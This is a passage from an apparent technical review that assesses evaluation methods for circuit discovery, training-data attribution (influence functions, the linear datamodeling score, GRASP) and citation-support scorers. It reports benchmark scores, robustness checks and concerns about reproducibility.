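Measuring each connection's effect exactly doesn't guarantee a good score. On IOI with Qwen-2.5, exact patching has a CMD of 0.49, where lower is better, while the approximation with integrated gradients on inputs has 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching used too few examples because it is slow, and that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second explanation resembles the problem of the bird with redundant parts, except that here the method removes one connection at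 a time and the benchmark removes many.

Participants upload their circuits, and the benchmark evaluates them on a private test set that participants can't see, which prevents tuning on the test data. For IOI, the private sentences also contain names and objects that don't occur in the public ones. Both sets use the same ablation, so the private set tests circuits on new examples but not under a new intervention.

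Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuits part of the competition. One of them, Isolating Path Effects, scores whole paths through the network. On IOI it had a CPR of 2.24 with GPT-2, close to the best score of 2.43, but only 0.35 with Qwen-2.5, where several methods scored above 1.6. A method's ranking on one model was therefore a poor guide to its ranking on the other. The older methods' CMD scores match those in the MIB paper to two decimals, but this doesn't show that the scores were independently reproduced, because the organisers may have reused them or re-evaluated the same circuits.

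*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, a method that changes how gradients pass through the model, on Llama-3.1. RelP's CMD, averaged over three random seeds, is the best on three tasks and the second best on the other two. The paper takes the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues. This is reasonable because the protocol is fixed, but rerunning one older method would have confirmed that the setup was the same.

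*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JunTALearner, with the released circuits of another method, MAttr, on the public test data. MAttr has the higher CPR, but JunTALearner has a much better CMD. Summed over the 12 combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD is 9.1 for JunTALearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs are about 0.24 and 0.92. MAttr's average is worse than that of random circuits in the MIB paper, mostly because its circuits outperform the full model. Outperforming the full model would be a fault if the circuits were meant to explain the model's behaviour, but not if the goal were to find the components that help with the task.

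### Influence functions and retraining

Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for its effect on a prediction. The most direct way to measure that effect is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example, trains the model again, and records how the prediction changes. Doing this for every example takes far too much computation, so influence functions use the trained model to estimate the change without retraining.

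Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, give the derivation. Suppose training minimises a total loss in which example i has weight αᵢ, normally 1. At the minimum the gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero when αᵢ changes slightly. This determines how the model's parameters θ must move:

∂θ/∂αᵢ = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where n is the number of examples, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. For a test loss L, removing the example should therefore raise L by about

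(1/n) ∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

A model with one parameter θ is trained on the values 1, 2 and 6, with loss ½(θ − z)² for each value z. Training sets θ to the mean, 3. The influence formula predicts that θ will fall to 2 if the 6 is removed, but retraining gives 1.5. If the weight of the 6 only falls from 1 to 0.9, the formula predicts 2.900 and retraining gives 2.897. The formula correctly describes the response to a small change in weight, and the error comes from extending it to complete removal.

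In this model the error shrinks as the dataset grows. With deep networks, another problem is that the derivation requires a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which a large network may never reach. Retraining can also end in a different solution, while the formula describes only how the current one would shift. Influence functions can therefore predict the effect of local reweighting accurately and still fail a leave-one-out test, so whether we count that failure as an error depends on which of the two we want them to predict.

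### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions for whole subsets of the training data. Researchers draw many subsets, retrain the model on each and measure how well it does on a target task. The LDS is Spearman's correlation between the predicted and the measured results:

LDS = Spearman( Û(S_b), U(S_b) ), over subsets b = 1 to B

where U is minus the test loss after training on subset S_b, and Û is the prediction. Methods that give one number per example predict the result for a subset by adding up the numbers. This ignores redundancy. If two documents contain the same fact, losing one may cost nothing while losing both costs a lot.

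GRASP subtracts a penalty when the examples in a subset push the model in the same direction. If uᵢ is the direction in which example i moves the parameters, the penalty is proportional to

‖Σ uᵢ‖² = Σ ‖uᵢ‖² + 2 Σ uᵢ · uⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of examples. In practice GRASP uses compressed summaries of each example instead of the full directions. Min and colleagues compared it with BM25, a text-search formula that matches words, and with two methods based on gradients, TracIn and TRAK. They used a language model with 50 million parameters and a pool of 10 billion tokens.

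| Target task | BM25 | TracIn | TRAK | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.059 | 0.312 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.029 | 0.220 | 0.167 | 0.457 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.064 | 0.151 | 0.182 | 0.350 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.089 | 0.163 | −0.062 | 0.260 |
| SciQ | 0.187 | 0.223 | 0.242 | 0.424 |

GRASP ranks first on every task, while the order of TracIn and TRAK varies by task. The test on SciQ, a set of science questions, used 50 subsets. The correlation between unrelated rankings of 50 items has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the gap of 0.019 between TRAK and TracIn on SciQ is too small to rank them.

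The table shows correlations for the whole task. When Min and colleagues instead average over individual evaluation items, GRASP's score on SciQ is 0.224, about half its task-level score.

The effect of retraining noise was also checked by training on 30 of the SciQ subsets with three different seeds. The methods kept the same order as before, with GRASP scoring 0.414 ± 0.046, TRAK 0.235 ± 0.041, TracIn 0.216 ± 0.038 and BM25 0.181 ± 0.035. These ranges reflect only variation between seeds, because the subsets stayed fixed. A new draw of 30 subsets could change the scores by considerably more.

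GRASP has a few weights that researchers set using the measured results of retraining on development tasks. Min and colleagues tested how well these weights carry over.

| Weights set on | SciQ | Logical reasoning | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.420 | 0.298 | 0.309 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.333 | 0.470 | 0.307 |
| Both | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.314 |

Setting GRASP's penalty weights on another task lowers its score by 0.087 on SciQ and 0.172 on logical reasoning. Its scores still exceed those of the older methods, so tuning on the test task doesn't fully explain its lead. But the tuning does give GRASP information about retraining that TracIn and TRAK lack. Without the penalty terms, GRASP averages 0.086 over the five tasks, below TracIn's 0.174.

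Part of GRASP's lead also doesn't depend on knowing which examples are redundant. When Min and colleagues randomly shuffled the similarities between pairs of examples, GRASP's average fell from 0.360 to 0.237, which was still above TracIn's.

The ranking also changes with the share of the data that each subset keeps. The "additive" column is GRASP without its penalty.

| Share kept (SciQ) | BM25 | Additive | GRASP |
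|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.153 | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.297 | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 80% | 0.230 | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0.187 | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 95% | −0.688 | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 99% | −0.075 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

At 99%, GRASP has no advantage over the additive version. This fits the theory, because the penalty for interactions matters less when only a few examples are missing. BM25 is ahead of the additive version up to 80% and behind it from 90% on. Its score of −0.688 at 95% is so far from the neighbouring scores that it may come from a small or unusual set of subsets. Any report of an LDS should state the share of examples kept, just as any report of an IDSDS should state the number of patches.

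The evidence on reproduction is weak. Min and colleagues repeated their own retraining, but they don't report checking their versions of TracIn and TRAK against published scores. They describe their versions of LESS and DataInf as adaptations rather than exact reproductions. The GRASP code is public, but the training corpus is not, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment exactly.

### Checking generated text against its sources

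For systems that retrieve documents and write answers with citations, attribution usually means that the cited passage supports the sentence, as judged by people. This doesn't show whether the model used the passage. The model may have generated the sentence from information learned in training and cited a supporting passage afterwards, and the citation would still count as correct.

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests eight automatic scorers that rate how well a passage supports a sentence. The next table includes four of them: word overlap, BERTScore (which compares a language model's representations of the words), a model trained on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one text follows from another, and MiniCheck, a purpose-built fact checker. The table gives each scorer's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

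| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | MNLI model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| LFQA | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.791 |

The MNLI model is the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, and close to chance on LFQA, which has long answers. Of the 28 pairs of scorers, 23 change order between the two datasets. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because a harder dataset would lower the scores without reversing the ranking.

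Long answers alone don't explain the collapse either, because the same model does best on HAGRID, where the answers are also long. Passage length is a likelier cause. Passages average 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, and HAGRID's are short. Letting the model read 512 tokens instead of 256 didn't help, with scores of 0.527 and 0.531. The model may have trouble combining evidence from many sentences, but Ding and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause. A related model trained on another dataset scored 0.720 on LFQA, so not all models of this type fail equally.

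Ding and colleagues then repeated the audit on eight other datasets. The MNLI model's AUROC ranged from 0.494 to 0.946 across them, and four different scorers ranked first on at least one dataset. MiniCheck ranked first on four of the eight and trailed the top scorer by 0.015 on average. The datasets come from a collection introduced in the same paper as MiniCheck, so they may suit it better than others would. The repeated audit confirms that rankings change between datasets, but it doesn't check any scorer against a previously published score.

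Choosing the scorer with the best average on known datasets worked badly. Ding and colleagues held out each of the first four datasets in turn, picked the scorer with the best average on the other three, and compared it with the best scorer on the held-out dataset.

| Dataset left out | Scorer picked | AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.212 |
| LFQA | MNLI model | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.055 |
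| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.041 |

The average loss is 0.172, most of it from two datasets. Using MiniCheck throughout would have lost only 0.044, but knowing that in advance would have required labels from all four datasets.

Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model used as a judge, was more consistent, scoring between 0.731 and 0.918 on the same four datasets at roughly 100 times the cost. However, 72 of its 480 ratings were missing, and leaving them out may have raised its scores. Counting each missing rating as 0.5 lowers the range to between 0.708 and 0.892.

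Replacing the human labels with labels from a model is riskier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other on 160 items (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47). Two models can share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that their labels are right.

Ding and colleagues recommend using human labels from the dataset being evaluated to choose a scorer. We estimate that an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 60 supported and 60 unsupported sentences. A sample of that size would easily have been enough to reveal the MNLI model's failure on LFQA, but not to reliably distinguish BERTScore from MiniCheck there.
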